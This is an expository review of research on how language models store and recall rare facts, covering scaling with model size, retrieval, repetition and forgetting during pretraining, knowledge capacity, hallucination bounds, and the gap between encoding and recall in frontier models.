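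"Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge" plots the accuracy of the BLOOM models on questions from Natural Questions that had fewer than 100 relevant documents. Accuracy rose almost linearly with the logarithm of model size, and the paper extends this line to estimate how large a model would have to be for competitive accuracy on rare questions. The introduction puts the size at one quadrillion parameters (10¹⁵), about 5,700 times the largest BLOOM model, while a later passage puts it above one quintillion (10¹⁸). This thousandfold difference shows how uncertain such a long extrapolation is. The required size also varied with the model family and the set of questions.

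This 2023 forecast was based on the models of that time. Storage may no longer be the main obstacle. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, found that frontier models store nearly all the facts in their test but still often fail to recall them.

The link between size and accuracy on rare facts also appears in newer models. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) tested 93 open models, ranging from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, on 1,400 questions at seven levels of obscurity. Accuracy again rose almost linearly with the logarithm of model size. Newer models did no better than older ones of the same size, although small models became much better at reasoning over the same period. A model can learn a general method for reasoning tasks such as solving equations, but it has to store individual facts, such as the founding year of each museum,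 separately.

Li dropped questions that a weaker reference model got right and a stronger one got wrong, which probably makes the line look straighter. Even the largest open models can't reliably recall much of the long tail of facts. One with 1.6 trillion parameters could not reliably name the field and one piece of work of a computer scientist with 10 to 50 citations.

Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, combined size and frequency in one formula. They asked models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics, then scored the references from 0 to 1 on whether they were real, accurate and relevant. For 16 models with known sizes, the best fit was:

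quality = σ(1.48 log₁₀ P + 0.46 log₁₀ S − 5.19)

P is the number of parameters in billions, S is the number of scholarly works on the topic, and σ is a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. For a model with 70 billion parameters, the formula predicts a quality of 0.25 on a topic with 1,000 works and 0.57 on a topic with a million. A model would need about 600 billion parameters to reach 0.57 on the topic with 1,000 works. Model size and topic frequency together explain 60% of the variation in quality.

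Larger models also recalled papers that were less famous. The real papers that Llama 3.1 8B produced had a median of 2,419 citations, compared with 806 for the 405-billion-parameter version. This fits the idea that a larger model needs fewer repetitions to learn a fact, though citations, like page views, are only a proxy for frequency in the training text.

DeepSeek V4 Pro, the largest model with a published size in the study, scored 0.90 on climate change, which has about 1.2 million works, and 0.43 on preventing school dropout in rural areas, which has 32. Smith and colleagues estimate that a model would need about 50 trillion parameters to score 0.90 on the smaller topic, though the rounded coefficients in the formula give about 33 trillion. Both numbers are far below a quadrillion parameters, but the tasks differ too much for a direct comparison. Ten correct references would also cover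 almost a third of the 32 works on the smaller topic, so the request is harder for reasons other than frequency.

### Giving the model the document

Retrieval avoids the need to memorise a rare fact. A search program looks for relevant passages and adds them to the prompt, so the model can take the answer from them. This suits any subject that is written down somewhere but seldom repeated. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) gives local statutes and the procedural rules of lower courts as examples of things that models often get wrong.

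Kandpal and colleagues tried retrieval with BM25, a standard search method that ranks passages by the words they share with the question, giving more weight to unusual words. They added the top three Wikipedia passages to each prompt. GPT-Neo models improved at every level of frequency, most of all on rare facts. BM25 was somewhat better at finding passages about common facts, so retrieval reduced the advantage of frequency without removing it.

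On the 4,000 least popular questions in PopQA, a model of 2.7 billion parameters with a single retrieved paragraph also beat the larger davinci-003 without retrieval. But retrieval could also lower accuracy, as the results for davinci-003 on the whole set show.

| | Right with the retrieved paragraph | Wrong with the retrieved paragraph |
|---|---|---|
| Right from memory | 24% of questions | 10% |
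| Wrong from memory | 17% | 49% |

With the paragraph, the model's answers changed from wrong to right on 17% of the questions and from right to wrong on 10%, a net improvement of 7 points. The paragraph contained the correct answer for 88% of the questions it gained but only 14% of those it lost, so in most of these losses the model had replaced a correct answer from memory with something from an unhelpful text.

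Mallen and colleagues therefore retrieved text only when the subject's page views fell below a threshold, which they set separately for each type of question. Their best system got 46.5% right, 5.3 points more than any system that treated all questions alike. The method works because page views roughly predict whether the model already knows the answer.

In *NanoKnow*, Gu, Jedidi and Lin (2026) tested whether frequency still matters once the model is given the right document. They used nanochat, a family of small models whose entire pretraining corpus is public. For each question, they retrieved up to 100 candidate documents from the corpus, kept those that contained the answer, and had another language model check whether the surrounding text answered the question. The number of documents that passed is closer to the number of passages that state a fact than a count of entity pairs is, although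 it cannot exceed 100.

Models with 1.9 and 2.2 billion parameters were more than twice as accurate from memory on questions with more than 50 supporting documents as on questions with 1 to 5. The smallest models, with 561 million parameters, showed no such rise and answered only about 1% of questions correctly. Models rarely answered questions with no supporting documents correctly. On Natural Questions, one of the 1.9-billion-parameter models got 0.8% of these right, compared with 19.6% of questions that had supporting documents.

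Gu and colleagues then gave the models a passage of about 200 words from the training corpus that contained the answer, so they only had to read it there. Accuracy on Natural Questions roughly doubled for the larger models. Accuracy still rose with the number of supporting documents, but less steeply, especially on SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages.

This conflicts with the earlier result for GPT-Neo models, which did worse on frequent facts when given the right passage. The source of the passages may explain part of the difference. Kandpal and colleagues used the Wikipedia page that annotators had matched to the question. A passage from an ordinary web page may mention the answer only in passing, and a model that has partly learned the fact will find the answer there more easily.

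Gu and colleagues also compared SQuAD questions that had support in the corpus with questions that did not, giving the model the original Wikipedia passage each time. Under exact-match scoring, the 1.9-billion-parameter model got 67.2% of the supported questions and 55.4% of the unsupported ones right. When another language model judged the answers more leniently, the gap shrank from about 12 points to about 5. Much of the original gap may therefore come from the form of the answers, since a long or oddly phrased answer is less likely to appear word for word in any corpus and is harder to reproduce exactly. The remaining 5 points could reflect useful background knowledge, but Gu and colleagues did not change the training data, so they cannot rule out that the supported questions were simply easier.

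Irrelevant text reduced the benefit of retrieval here too. With only the right passage, another of the 1.9-billion-parameter models answered 49.2% of the supported Natural Questions correctly. Adding one irrelevant passage between the right passage and the question lowered this to 44.7%, and adding four lowered it to 37.8%. With only an irrelevant passage, the model answered 19.4% correctly, slightly less than the 22.6% it got from memory alone.

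## How many repetitions a fact needs

Deleting a fact's documents from the training text makes a model worse at recalling that fact, but it does not show how much each document contributed. To measure that, researchers need to control exactly when a model trains on the fact, so Chang and colleagues inserted invented facts into the pretraining of partly trained OLMo models.

### What a single exposure does

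The researchers had GPT-4 write 120 passages. They inserted 40 into the training data once, repeated 40 word for word, and repeated 40 as paraphrases. The repeated passages appeared ten times, 100 training steps apart, where a step is one batch of about 4.2 million tokens. After 1,000 steps, the models trained for another 1,500 steps on ordinary text.

Chang and colleagues measured the probability that the model gave to the last few words of a sentence, rather than asking it questions. For a passage about political reform on Mars, they gave the model a sentence up to the word "under" and recorded the probability of "Zorgon's leadership". Other tests used a reworded sentence, or one that combined several statements from the passage. The results are in log probabilities, so adding a fixed amount multiplies the probability by a fixed factor.

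Each exposure raised the probability within a few dozen steps. It then fell while the model trained on other text, and the next exposure raised it again from a higher starting point. The gain was largest for the exact sentence and smallest for the combined statements. The 7-billion-parameter model gained more per exposure than the 1-billion-parameter model. But a model that had trained on 1.5 trillion tokens gained no more per exposure than one that had trained on 170 billion. More pretraining does not seem to make a model learn new facts faster, so it probably improves factual knowledge by adding exposures.

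### Forgetting between exposures

The share of the gain that remained fell in a nearly straight line when plotted against the logarithm of time. Every tenfold increase in the number of steps therefore removed about the same share. For exact copies and exact test sentences, the 7-billion-parameter model from the middle of pretraining lost about 25 percentage points per tenfold increase. Extending the line gives a complete loss after about 105 billion tokens, or 25,000 steps. The share left t steps after the last exposure is then roughly:

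R(t) = 0.25 × log₁₀(25,000 / t)

Suppose each exposure adds one unit of log probability, and the formula applies to the total gain so far. If the fact appears every 1,000 steps, 35% of the gain is left at the next exposure. The gain goes from 1 down to 0.35, up to 1.35, down to 0.47, up to 1.47, and so on, until it peaks at about 1.54 after each exposure. If the fact appears every 100,000 steps, then under the formula none of the gain is left at the next exposure, and the model starts again from zero.

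| Steps between exposures | Share of the gain left at the next exposure | Eventual level just before an exposure | Eventual level just after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 60% | 1.50 | 2.50 |
| 1,000 | 35% | 0.54 | 1.54 |
| 10,000 | 10% | 0.11 | 1.11 |
| 100,000 | 0% | 0 | 1.00 |

In this example, the level depends on how often the fact appears, not on how long training lasts. Chang and colleagues use the term "learnability threshold" for the longest interval between appearances of a fact at which a model can still accumulate knowledge of it. They suggest that much of the long tail appears less often than that.

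The bottom two rows of the table are the least certain, because the researchers measured forgetting for only 1,500 steps. They also warn that the real threshold probably varies between facts, partly because related facts in the corpus may help. The threshold also depends on the training settings. When they used batches one sixteenth the size, the estimated point at which a fact is completely forgotten fell from 105 billion tokens to about 2.8 billion. Forgetting was slower late in pretraining, but only because the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment, was lower by then.

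Chang and colleagues did not test whether the models could state the invented facts, so their results don't show how many exposures a model needs to answer correctly. *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* (2026) estimates this using multiple-choice questions about invented facts inserted into natural pretraining text. Accuracy rose quickly over the first 300 exposures and levelled off at around 1,000. Kandpal and colleagues had found much slower learning for real facts, perhaps because their method tends to overcount exposures.

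A model can also stop giving an answer without having lost most of what it learned. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) describes models trained on one new fact after another. For some facts taught by repeating the same statement, the models later gave no correct answers, but the facts kept about 69% of their original gain in log probability. More than two thirds of the wrong answers gave the newest fact instead. Competition from other facts can therefore prevent a model from recalling a fact that it still partly stores.

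### Copies and paraphrases

Exact copies raised the probability more per exposure than paraphrases did, even on the reworded sentences. Chang and colleagues found that the models also tended to forget copied passages faster, and about 1,000 steps after the last insertion the two kinds of repetition had produced similar gains. They suggest that faster forgetting helps explain why removing duplicates from a corpus improves models.

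The difference in forgetting between training on copies and training on paraphrases is small and inconsistent. On reworded sentences, the 7-billion-parameter model from the middle of pretraining lost 25 points per tenfold increase in time when trained on copies and 23 when trained on paraphrases. The 1-billion-parameter model at the same stage lost 22 points with copies and 26 with paraphrases.

There is better evidence that varied wording makes a fact easier to use. After training on paraphrases, the 7-billion-parameter model did almost as well on reworded sentences as on the originals. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, cite a more extreme result from their earlier work with invented biographies. When each biography always appeared in the same words, models could recite it, but even after training on questions about some of the people, they could answer almost none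 about the others. A thousand copies of one encyclopaedia entry on Dante might therefore teach a model to recite the entry without making it good at answering questions about him.

### How much a model can store

Repetition also affects how much of its capacity a model can use. Allen-Zhu and Li measured this in bits. A fact with n equally likely values contains log₂ n bits of information, so a university chosen at random from 300 contains about 8.2 bits. Their invented people also had a birth date, birth city, major, employer and pronoun, which brought the total to about 47.6 bits per person. The city of work added nothing because it followed from the employer.

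"Physics of Language Models: Part 3.3, Knowledge Capacity Scaling Laws" trained models with 1 million to 500 million parameters on biographies of between 10,000 and 10 million people. With 1,000 exposures to each fact, the models could store about 2 bits per parameter, and none exceeded 2.3. With 100 exposures, they could store about 1 bit per parameter, so ten times as many exposures only doubled the amount stored. Leaving aside the capacity needed to store names, a model with 100 million parameters could learn the details of about 4 million people at 1,000 exposures and 2 million at 100.

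The figure of 2 bits per parameter comes from one kind of synthetic data. Li cites a later estimate of about 3.6 bits for similar models, from a study that tried to separate memorisation from generalisation. Even at 2 bits, a 7-billion-parameter model could store 14 billion bits, which Allen-Zhu and Li estimate is more than all the knowledge in English Wikipedia and English textbooks. Real models of that size know much less.

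Other text in the corpus helps explain the gap. In another experiment, Allen-Zhu and Li took only an eighth of the training tokens from the target biographies, the ones they wanted the model to learn. The rest described 100 million other people, far too many for it to learn. With 100 exposures to each target fact, the amount stored fell by a factor of 20 compared with training on the target biographies alone. With 1,000 exposures, it was still lower by a factor of 1.3 than with 100 exposures and none of the other biographies.

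Filler did no harm when it described the same 1,000 people over and over, presumably because the model learned it quickly and had little left to learn from it. Putting a special marker at the start of each useful biography also reduced the loss at 100 exposures from a factor of 20 to a factor of 2. Allen-Zhu and Li suggest that web addresses could work the same way, because a model could learn which sites contain the most knowledge.

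### A threshold for rare sources

Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, mixed invented biographies with ordinary web text and found abrupt changes in how much the models learned as the share of biographies rose. A 410-million-parameter model trained on 1.28 million biographies remembered almost nothing when biographies made up 30% or less of the training text, but got about 80% of the details right at 40%. A 70-million-parameter model trained on 320,000 biographies remembered almost nothing at 25% or less and improved steadily above 30%.

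Training for longer barely helped below the threshold. With biographies at 20% of the text, the researchers trained the smaller model on 512 billion tokens, 16 times as many as before. Each biography appeared about 3,000 times, but accuracy was still near zero. Allen-Zhu and Li's models had filled their capacity after a third as many exposures, so no fixed number of repetitions guarantees that a model will learn a fact.

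Forgetting over long intervals is an unlikely explanation. In that run, each biography appeared about once every 170 million tokens, whereas Chang and colleagues estimated that a fact would take about 105 billion tokens to fade completely. But their model was 100 times larger, and a smaller model may forget faster.

Gu, Lyu and colleagues explain the threshold by limited capacity. Training reduces a model's average prediction error, or loss, so capacity goes to whatever reduces it most. Storing a fact reduces the loss in proportion to how often the fact appears. Using the same capacity to predict web text better also reduces the loss, but with diminishing returns as the model grows. If the loss on web text falls with model size M as M^(−α), the benefit of a little more capacity falls as M^(−(α+1)). A model should therefore learn a fact only if its frequency exceeds a threshold f that follows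 the same rule:

f ∝ 1 / M^(α+1)

To test this, the researchers divided 10,000 biographies into 100 groups that appeared at different frequencies. They predicted an exponent of 1.283 from web-text loss and measured 1.152 from the threshold frequencies. At the measured exponent, a model ten times larger can learn facts that are about 14 times rarer. This could explain why larger models recall more of the rare facts even when trained on the same text.

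The theory also implies, oddly, that removing part of a source can help a model learn more from it. With all 1.28 million biographies, the 410-million-parameter model had learned almost nothing when their share of the training data was low enough to preserve its general abilities. When the researchers discarded half of the biographies and repeated the rest more often, accuracy over the full set rose to 37.5%. When they kept 62.5% of the biographies, each one was again too rare, and accuracy was near zero.

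A similar approach worked on real Wikipedia biographies of 275,000 people. Adding short lines containing only a name, birth date and occupation roughly tripled how often each fact appeared without increasing the share of biographical text, and the model learned 20 times as many facts.

Accuracy on trivia questions rises smoothly with document counts, even though a model may learn each fact quite suddenly. Gu, Lyu and colleagues point out that real facts differ in difficulty and so may have different thresholds, which could make average accuracy rise gradually. They also used PopQA's page views to look for the threshold for real facts. In three families of models, larger models generally reached 60% accuracy on less popular subjects, but page views rank obscure subjects too poorly to locate a threshold precisely. Merullo and colleagues report another kind of frequency threshold, in how models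 represent relations internally.

Further pretraining of a finished model also does little for rare facts. *What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?* (2026) reports that an entity's frequency in the original pretraining text was the best predictor of whether a model would learn or retain updated facts about it. Models learned facts about frequent entities in the first few passes over the new text and then partly lost them. They learned little about rare entities, and some facts were not learned by any model. When a Llama model with 1 billion parameters was trained on the same documents 100 times, its recall peaked after three to five passes and then collapsed.

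### Errors and facts that appear only once

Hallucinations are plausible but false statements, such as a confident answer with the wrong birthday. A model with a perfect memory would still make such mistakes about facts that its training text never stated. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) estimates how many by counting the facts that appear exactly once in that text.

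The argument uses the Good–Turing estimate from statistics. If many items in a sample appear only once, there are probably many more that have not appeared at all. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), a later version of the work published in *Nature*, gives the probability that the next item will be new as approximately the fraction of the sample made up of items that occur exactly once.

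Suppose a tiny corpus contains ten statements about birthdays. Six give Einstein's, two give Marie Curie's, and two other people have one statement each. The singleton rate is 20%, because it is the share of statements (2 of 10) rather than of people (2 of 4). The next statement would have roughly a 20% chance of being about somebody new. A base model has learned to produce birthday statements in similar proportions, so it will try to give birthdays for people who are not in its data. It will get nearly all of these wrong because it has no way to work them out.

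Kalai and colleagues prove that, with a probability of at least 99%, the model's error rate satisfies:

error rate ≥ sr − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here sr is the singleton rate, N is the number of training examples, and E is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any question, which is 364 for birthdays. The last term, δ, measures how badly calibrated the model is. With a singleton rate of 20% and 100 million examples, the two middle terms subtract about 0.5 and 1.5 percentage points, so a perfectly calibrated model makes errors at least 18% of the time. With a million examples, the lower bound falls to about 8%.

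The probabilities a calibrated model gives to answers match how often those answers occur. The theorem requires only a weak form of this. It considers all the answers to which the model gives a probability above 1/E, and δ is the gap between their total probability under the model and their total share of the training distribution. Kalai and colleagues argue that δ should be small after pretraining, because otherwise simply scaling those probabilities up or down would reduce the loss. Post-training can make calibration worse. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-4 was well calibrated before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards.

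The theorem also assumes that the correct answers are random and independent of one another, so that no pattern can help the model guess. Birthdays nearly meet this assumption. Kalai and Vempala's *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) proved an earlier version of the result and applied it only to arbitrary facts. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) explains that a model must observe an arbitrary fact to learn it, whereas the truth of a systematic fact follows from underlying rules. The argument therefore doesn't apply to the product of 23 and 18, and applies only partly to the country of an Italian village, which a model can guess from the village's name.

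The remaining assumptions are that the training text contains no errors, that each fact has only one phrasing, and that users ask about subjects in the same proportions as the corpus covers them. Kalai and colleagues expect real error rates to be higher when these conditions fail. But a user who asks only about Einstein would get fewer errors than the formula predicts.

The singleton rate measures how much is missing from the text, so the theorem does not show that a model forgets facts it has seen once. Kalai and colleagues also prove that a calibrated model can keep its error rate close to the singleton rate. Any facts that a real model saw but failed to learn would add further errors.

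It also doesn't make hallucination inevitable for assistants, which can avoid these errors by saying that they don't know. Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, reduced hallucination by deliberately making a model less calibrated, so that it put more probability on facts it had learned well. *Innovation* (2026) points out that the earlier version of the theorem guarantees nothing once the corpus is large enough relative to the number of statements that do not appear in it.

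### Predicting which facts a model will retain

If what a model learns depends largely on frequency and model size, developers should be able to predict it from the corpus. In *Beyond Scaling*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried to make such predictions for 12,671 facts and 24 models with 14 million to 176 billion parameters. They counted the documents that mention each fact's subject, its answer, or both. To reduce the effect of wording, they wrote 20 versions of each question and ran each version 20 times.

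Their measure adjusts co-occurrence for how common each entity is on its own. They give the example of company headquarters, where NVIDIA's should be easier to learn than Apple's because the word "Apple" appears in many unrelated contexts. If P(s), P(o) and P(s,o) are the shares of documents that contain the subject, the answer and both, the shared information is:

I = P(s,o) × log₂[P(s,o) / (P(s) × P(o))]

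In an invented corpus of a million documents, two companies each appear with their home city in 100 documents, and each city appears in 1,000. If the first company also appears in 1,000 documents, it occurs with its city 100 times as often as it would by chance. If the second appears in 10,000, the ratio is only 10. The formula gives the first fact twice as much shared information as the second, although their simple counts are equal.

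Jiang and colleagues take the logarithm of I, rescale it to between 0 and 1, and raise the result to a power that depends on model size. The table shows how much of the variation in accuracy each measure explains, where 1 is a perfect fit.

| Model | Co-occurrence only | Adjusted for how common each entity is | Also adjusted for model size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 160M | 0.454 | 0.522 | 0.526 |
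| GPT-J 6B | 0.631 | 0.862 | 0.865 |
| Pythia 12B | 0.602 | 0.853 | 0.856 |
| BLOOM 176B | 0.644 | 0.764 | 0.766 |

Nearly all the improvement comes from accounting for how common the entities are. The adjustment for model size could hardly have helped in this comparison, because each row covers a single model, whose size is the same for every fact. For Pythia 12B, the adjustment raises the measure to a power of about 1.03.

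These scores also make individual facts look more predictable than they are. Jiang and colleagues first averaged accuracy over groups of facts with similar values, which removes much of the variation between individual facts. For single facts, the typical error of the Pythia 12B predictions was about 27 percentage points, compared with 30 for co-occurrence alone. The method could help a developer estimate how well a model will learn a category of facts, but it predicts poorly whether the model will know a particular person's birthplace.

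Even for facts at the top of the scale, the fitted lines predict only 53% to 63% accuracy for the largest models in four of the families. Jiang and colleagues take this as evidence of an upper limit on what pretraining alone can achieve. But these were base models that answered in varied formats and chose each word with some randomness, so they may have stored some of the facts they failed to produce. Most of the models were also several years old.

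A total count also leaves out how a fact is distributed across the corpus. When a question's probability varies a lot between the yearly models of Su and colleagues, some years' pages may cover the fact more than others. Models did worse on the questions with low variation, although one would expect them to do better on these if steady repetition were best.

At the earliest checkpoints, models did about equally well on both groups of questions. Over the second half of the checkpoints, accuracy on high-variation questions grew faster, by 2 points for every tenfold increase in training text, but this difference was not statistically significant when the researchers averaged the results within each of the four model families. The lead on high-variation questions was clearer at the end of training. After an adjustment for difficulty, it was 6.9 points on the science and general-knowledge tests,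 but only 0.5 on three tests of everyday reasoning.

The probability of the correct answer seems to matter more than the wording of the question. Su and colleagues grouped questions by how much more the correct answer's probability varied than the strongest wrong answer's. The group where this difference was high led in all 36 comparisons, by 12.3 points on average. Variation in the question alone gave a lead of only 2.1 points.

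One possible explanation is that questions with high variation depend on particular facts in the text, which a model keeps learning as it sees them more often, while questions with low variation may be hard for reasons that more text does little to fix. The results do not show that uneven coverage itself helps. Developers usually shuffle their training text, so a fact concentrated in one year's pages may still be spread evenly through training.

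## Facts that frontier models store but fail to recall

A model may get a trivia question wrong because it never learned the fact, or because it stored the fact but failed to produce it. Accuracy alone doesn't show which happened, so the work on document counts left open which of the two makes rare facts hard. Calderon and colleagues designed a test that separates storage, which they call encoding, from production, which they call recall. They found that leading models had encoded nearly all the facts in the test, including the obscure ones.

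### One fact through the test

The test set, WikiProfile, contains 2,150 facts from the opening paragraphs of Wikipedia articles. One comes from the article on Love and Money, a Scottish band that three former members of Friends Again formed with the bassist Bobby Paterson. Each fact has ten questions, four of them multiple choice. The table shows the other six, with scores for an imaginary model.

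| Task | What the model receives | Right answer | Correct answers out of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completion | The article's opening, cut off just before the bassist's name | Bobby Paterson | 7 |
| Question in context | The same opening, ending in a question about the bassist | Bobby Paterson | 8 |
| Direct question, close to the article's wording | The band's name and a question about its bassist | Bobby Paterson | 6 |
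| Direct question, everyday wording | The same | Bobby Paterson | 5 |
| Reverse question, close to the article's wording | The bassist's name and a question about his band | Love and Money | 3 |
| Reverse question, everyday wording | The same | Love and Money | 2 |

The model answers each question eight times, and a second model marks the answers. The grade is the share of answers marked correct, leaving out any that are only partly right or beside the point. A grade above 0.5 is a pass.

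A fact counts as encoded if the model passes at least one of the first two tasks, which imitate the text it probably trained on. It counts as known only if the model passes all four other tasks. The imaginary model has encoded the fact but does not know it, because it can identify the bassist from the band but not the reverse.

The researchers then ask the four questions again with thinking on, so the model writes intermediate text before it answers. If it now passes all four, it can recall the fact only with thinking. They always measure encoding without thinking, so that the model can't work out the answer from other facts.

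### What thirteen models stored and recalled

Calderon and colleagues tested 13 models from Google and OpenAI and collected more than four million answers. The table gives percentages of all gradable facts for six of the models. The last three columns divide the encoded facts.

| Model | Encoded | Recalled without thinking | Recalled only with thinking | Encoded but not recalled either way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
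| Gemini 3 Pro | 98.1 | 72.2 | 14.9 | 10.9 |
| GPT-5 | 95.3 | 61.6 | 21.5 | 12.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 92.1 | 56.6 | 17.9 | 17.6 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 76.4 | 36.2 | 8.6 | 31.6 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 42.9 | 10.4 | 3.6 | 28.9 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 14.3 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 13.0 |

When answering without thinking, Gemini 3 Pro had encoded but could not recall 26% of the facts, and for GPT-5 the figure was 34%. (The paper's introduction gives the range as 25% to 33%.) Very few of their errors came from facts they had not encoded.

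Between the Gemma models with 1 billion and 27 billion parameters, the share of facts that the model had not encoded fell from 85% to 23%. But the share that it had encoded and could not recall, even with thinking, rose from 13% to 32%, so the larger model could recall only some of the additional facts it stored.

Calderon and colleagues also compared facts from the least visited fifth of the Wikipedia pages with facts from the most visited fifth. Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 94.5% of the rare facts and 99.5% of the popular ones, a gap of 5 points. Among the facts it had encoded, it recalled 63.3% of the rare ones and 84.6% of the popular ones without thinking, a gap of 21 points. In other leading models the recall gap was often above 25 points.

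### Are rare facts learned after all?

These results change the usual explanation, given in Badhe and colleagues' survey, that models make errors on rare facts because they retain them only weakly. The quadrillion-parameter forecast and the poor scores on PopQA's obscure questions seemed to support this, but both rest on accuracy, which falls whether a model lacks a fact or cannot retrieve it. The explanation still works for small models. Gemma 3 4B failed to encode more than half of the facts. For the largest models, the test suggests that frequency now mainly affects how easily they recall a stored fact.

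The scoring rules exaggerate this contrast, though. A fact counts as encoded if the model passes at least one of two questions, and as known if it passes all four of four. Suppose a model passes any question about a popular fact with probability 0.96 and any question about a rare fact with probability 0.89, and that the results are independent. It would pass all four questions for 85% of popular facts and 63% of rare ones, almost exactly Gemini 3 Pro's recall figures. It would pass at least one of two questions for 99.8% of popular facts and 98.8% of rare ones. A 7-point difference in difficulty would then produce a 22-point gap in recall and a 1-point gap in encoding, even with no difference between storage and retrieval.

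The real distortion is probably smaller, because a model that answers one wording of a question correctly will usually answer the other correctly too. But it is not negligible, since GPT-5 recalled 83% of its encoded facts when only the two direct questions counted and about 65% when all four did.

The article's text may also help a model guess. The passage before the missing name has a median length of 100 words, and in the example it gives the band's city, year of formation and other members. A model that knows Glasgow's music scene well might narrow the bassist down to a few candidates. Calderon and colleagues tried to prevent this by having a model reject facts that looked easy to guess. The smallest Gemma model was given the same passages and completed only 14% of the facts, which is also evidence against guessing as the main explanation, but larger models are better at guessing. A more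 direct check would be to run the completion task on articles written after a model's training ended, where any success would have to come from guessing.

Even a genuine completion may show only that the model can recite a passage, as models trained on invented biographies in a single wording could. A rare fact may be in nearly the same situation if it appears in one Wikipedia article and a few copies of it. The model would then have stored the fact, but repetition in varied wording would have made it more useful.

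The main limitation of this result is its reliance on Wikipedia. Developers value Wikipedia as training text, and many other sites copy it, so even the facts on its least visited pages are probably better represented in training data than most obscure facts. Calderon and colleagues deliberately chose facts that models were likely to have encoded. Page visits are only a rough proxy for training counts, and the researchers expect real counts to show a larger effect of popularity.

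Results from outside Wikipedia suggest that leading models still have not learned some thinly covered facts. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, tested GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 models on stock index prices, basketball scores and winning lottery numbers from 2002 to 2024. They asked for each number outright, and also asked whether a proposed number was correct. The results fell into three stages:

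- With very little coverage, the models could neither produce the number nor recognise it.
- With more coverage, they could recognise it but often not produce it.
- With a great deal of coverage, they could do both.

Stock prices, which the researchers assumed had the most coverage, reached the last stage for earlier years than basketball scores did. Lottery numbers did not fully reach it for any year. For basketball games from around 2013, GPT-5.4 gave the right score half the time, accepted the right score 80% of the time and rejected a wrong one 88% of the time. The comparison between subjects is rough because the researchers did not count documents, and a string of lottery numbers is harder to produce than a single price. Change over time within a subject is better evidence because the form of the answer stays the same.

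Davidson and colleagues also found this order in a controlled experiment. They trained eight open models on 150 invented facts, such as the cure for a made-up disease, with ten paraphrases of each. The models learned to recognise the facts before they could produce them. When the researchers then trained the models on unrelated facts, the ability to produce the invented ones collapsed, while the ability to recognise them declined slowly and levelled off. The models had already been pretrained, so the experiment didn't test pretraining itself, but it suggests how a rare fact could end up stored in a form the model can't recall. The fact may appear often enough for the model to recognise it, but too seldom for the model to keep producing it.

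A harder test would draw its questions from text that models have hardly trained on. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) describes a set of 1,094 questions drawn from web text that is usually left out of training data. The set was built because leading models increasingly agree on common facts.

### Facts that are easier in one direction

Recall depends on the direction of the question as well as the popularity of the fact. GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of its encoded facts on direct questions and 74% on reverse ones. Earlier researchers called this the reversal curse, after finding that a model trained on "A is B" often cannot answer a question about what B is. One interpretation was that the model stores the link in only one direction.

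Calderon and colleagues use multiple-choice questions to argue against that interpretation. When the right answer was one of four options, nine of the 13 models did better on reverse questions than on direct ones, and the other four did about equally well on both. The models could therefore recognise the link in both directions. However, some wrong options may have been easy to eliminate. For example, one wrong option for the question about Bobby Paterson's band is Friends Again, which appears in the question as a different group.

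In *Supposedly Equivalent Facts That Aren't?*, He, He and colleagues (2025) connect the effect of direction to pretraining frequency. They counted how often names from a public database appear in Dolma, an 11-terabyte corpus released with the OLMo models. About two thirds of the names appeared fewer than 1,000 times, and about 5% appeared more than 100,000 times. They then chose relations that hold in both directions, such as being married or being siblings. The 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model accepted that Diego Maradona has a sibling named Raul Maradona, but not that Raul has a sibling named Diego.

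The table shows how often the 32-billion-parameter version accepted that two people were married, depending on which name came first. One name in each pair appeared at least 100,000 times.

| Appearances of the other name | Frequent name first | Rarer name first |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1,000 | 70.9% | 45.0% |
| 1,000 to 10,000 | 76.8% | 58.9% |
| 10,000 to 100,000 | 75.2% | 66.2% |

The gap shrank from 26 points to 9 as the rarer name became more common. When both names appeared at least 100,000 times, their order made no significant difference. The pattern was similar for siblings and twinned towns, but weak for places that share a border. So the same fact can be easy or hard to recall depending on whether the question starts from the well-known name, and the pair's overall frequency only partly explains the difficulty.

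He and colleagues suggest that famous people are more often the subject of a sentence, so their names come first. A text about Diego might mention Raul, but few texts start with Raul. They did not test this explanation by changing the training data. They also scored the models only on true statements, so a general tendency to say yes when a famous name comes first would produce the same results.

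These results contradict the multiple-choice results less than they seem to. The yes-or-no questions used pairs whose frequencies often differed more than a hundredfold, while Calderon and colleagues defined direction by the order of names in the article and did not count how often either name appeared. Their models were also mostly stronger and were given the answer choices.

Removing the name altogether lowers accuracy more for obscure subjects than for famous ones. In *ShadowBench*, Maharjan and Liu (2026) gave models multiple-choice questions about people and technology companies or products, then replaced the name with a description based on another fact. For little-known people in entertainment, accuracy fell by 20.6 points for GPT-5.4 and 16.7 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, even though both models could think before answering. The model has to identify the person before recalling something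 else about them, so some of the loss would occur even if models recalled facts equally well from any cue.

### Why thinking helps

Thinking helps models recall facts such as the name of a band's bassist, even though recall doesn't involve intermediate steps as arithmetic does. In the models trained to think, it recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that they had encoded but did not know directly. It recovered only 5% to 20% of the facts they had not encoded, which suggests that it mostly retrieves stored facts and seldom works out new ones.

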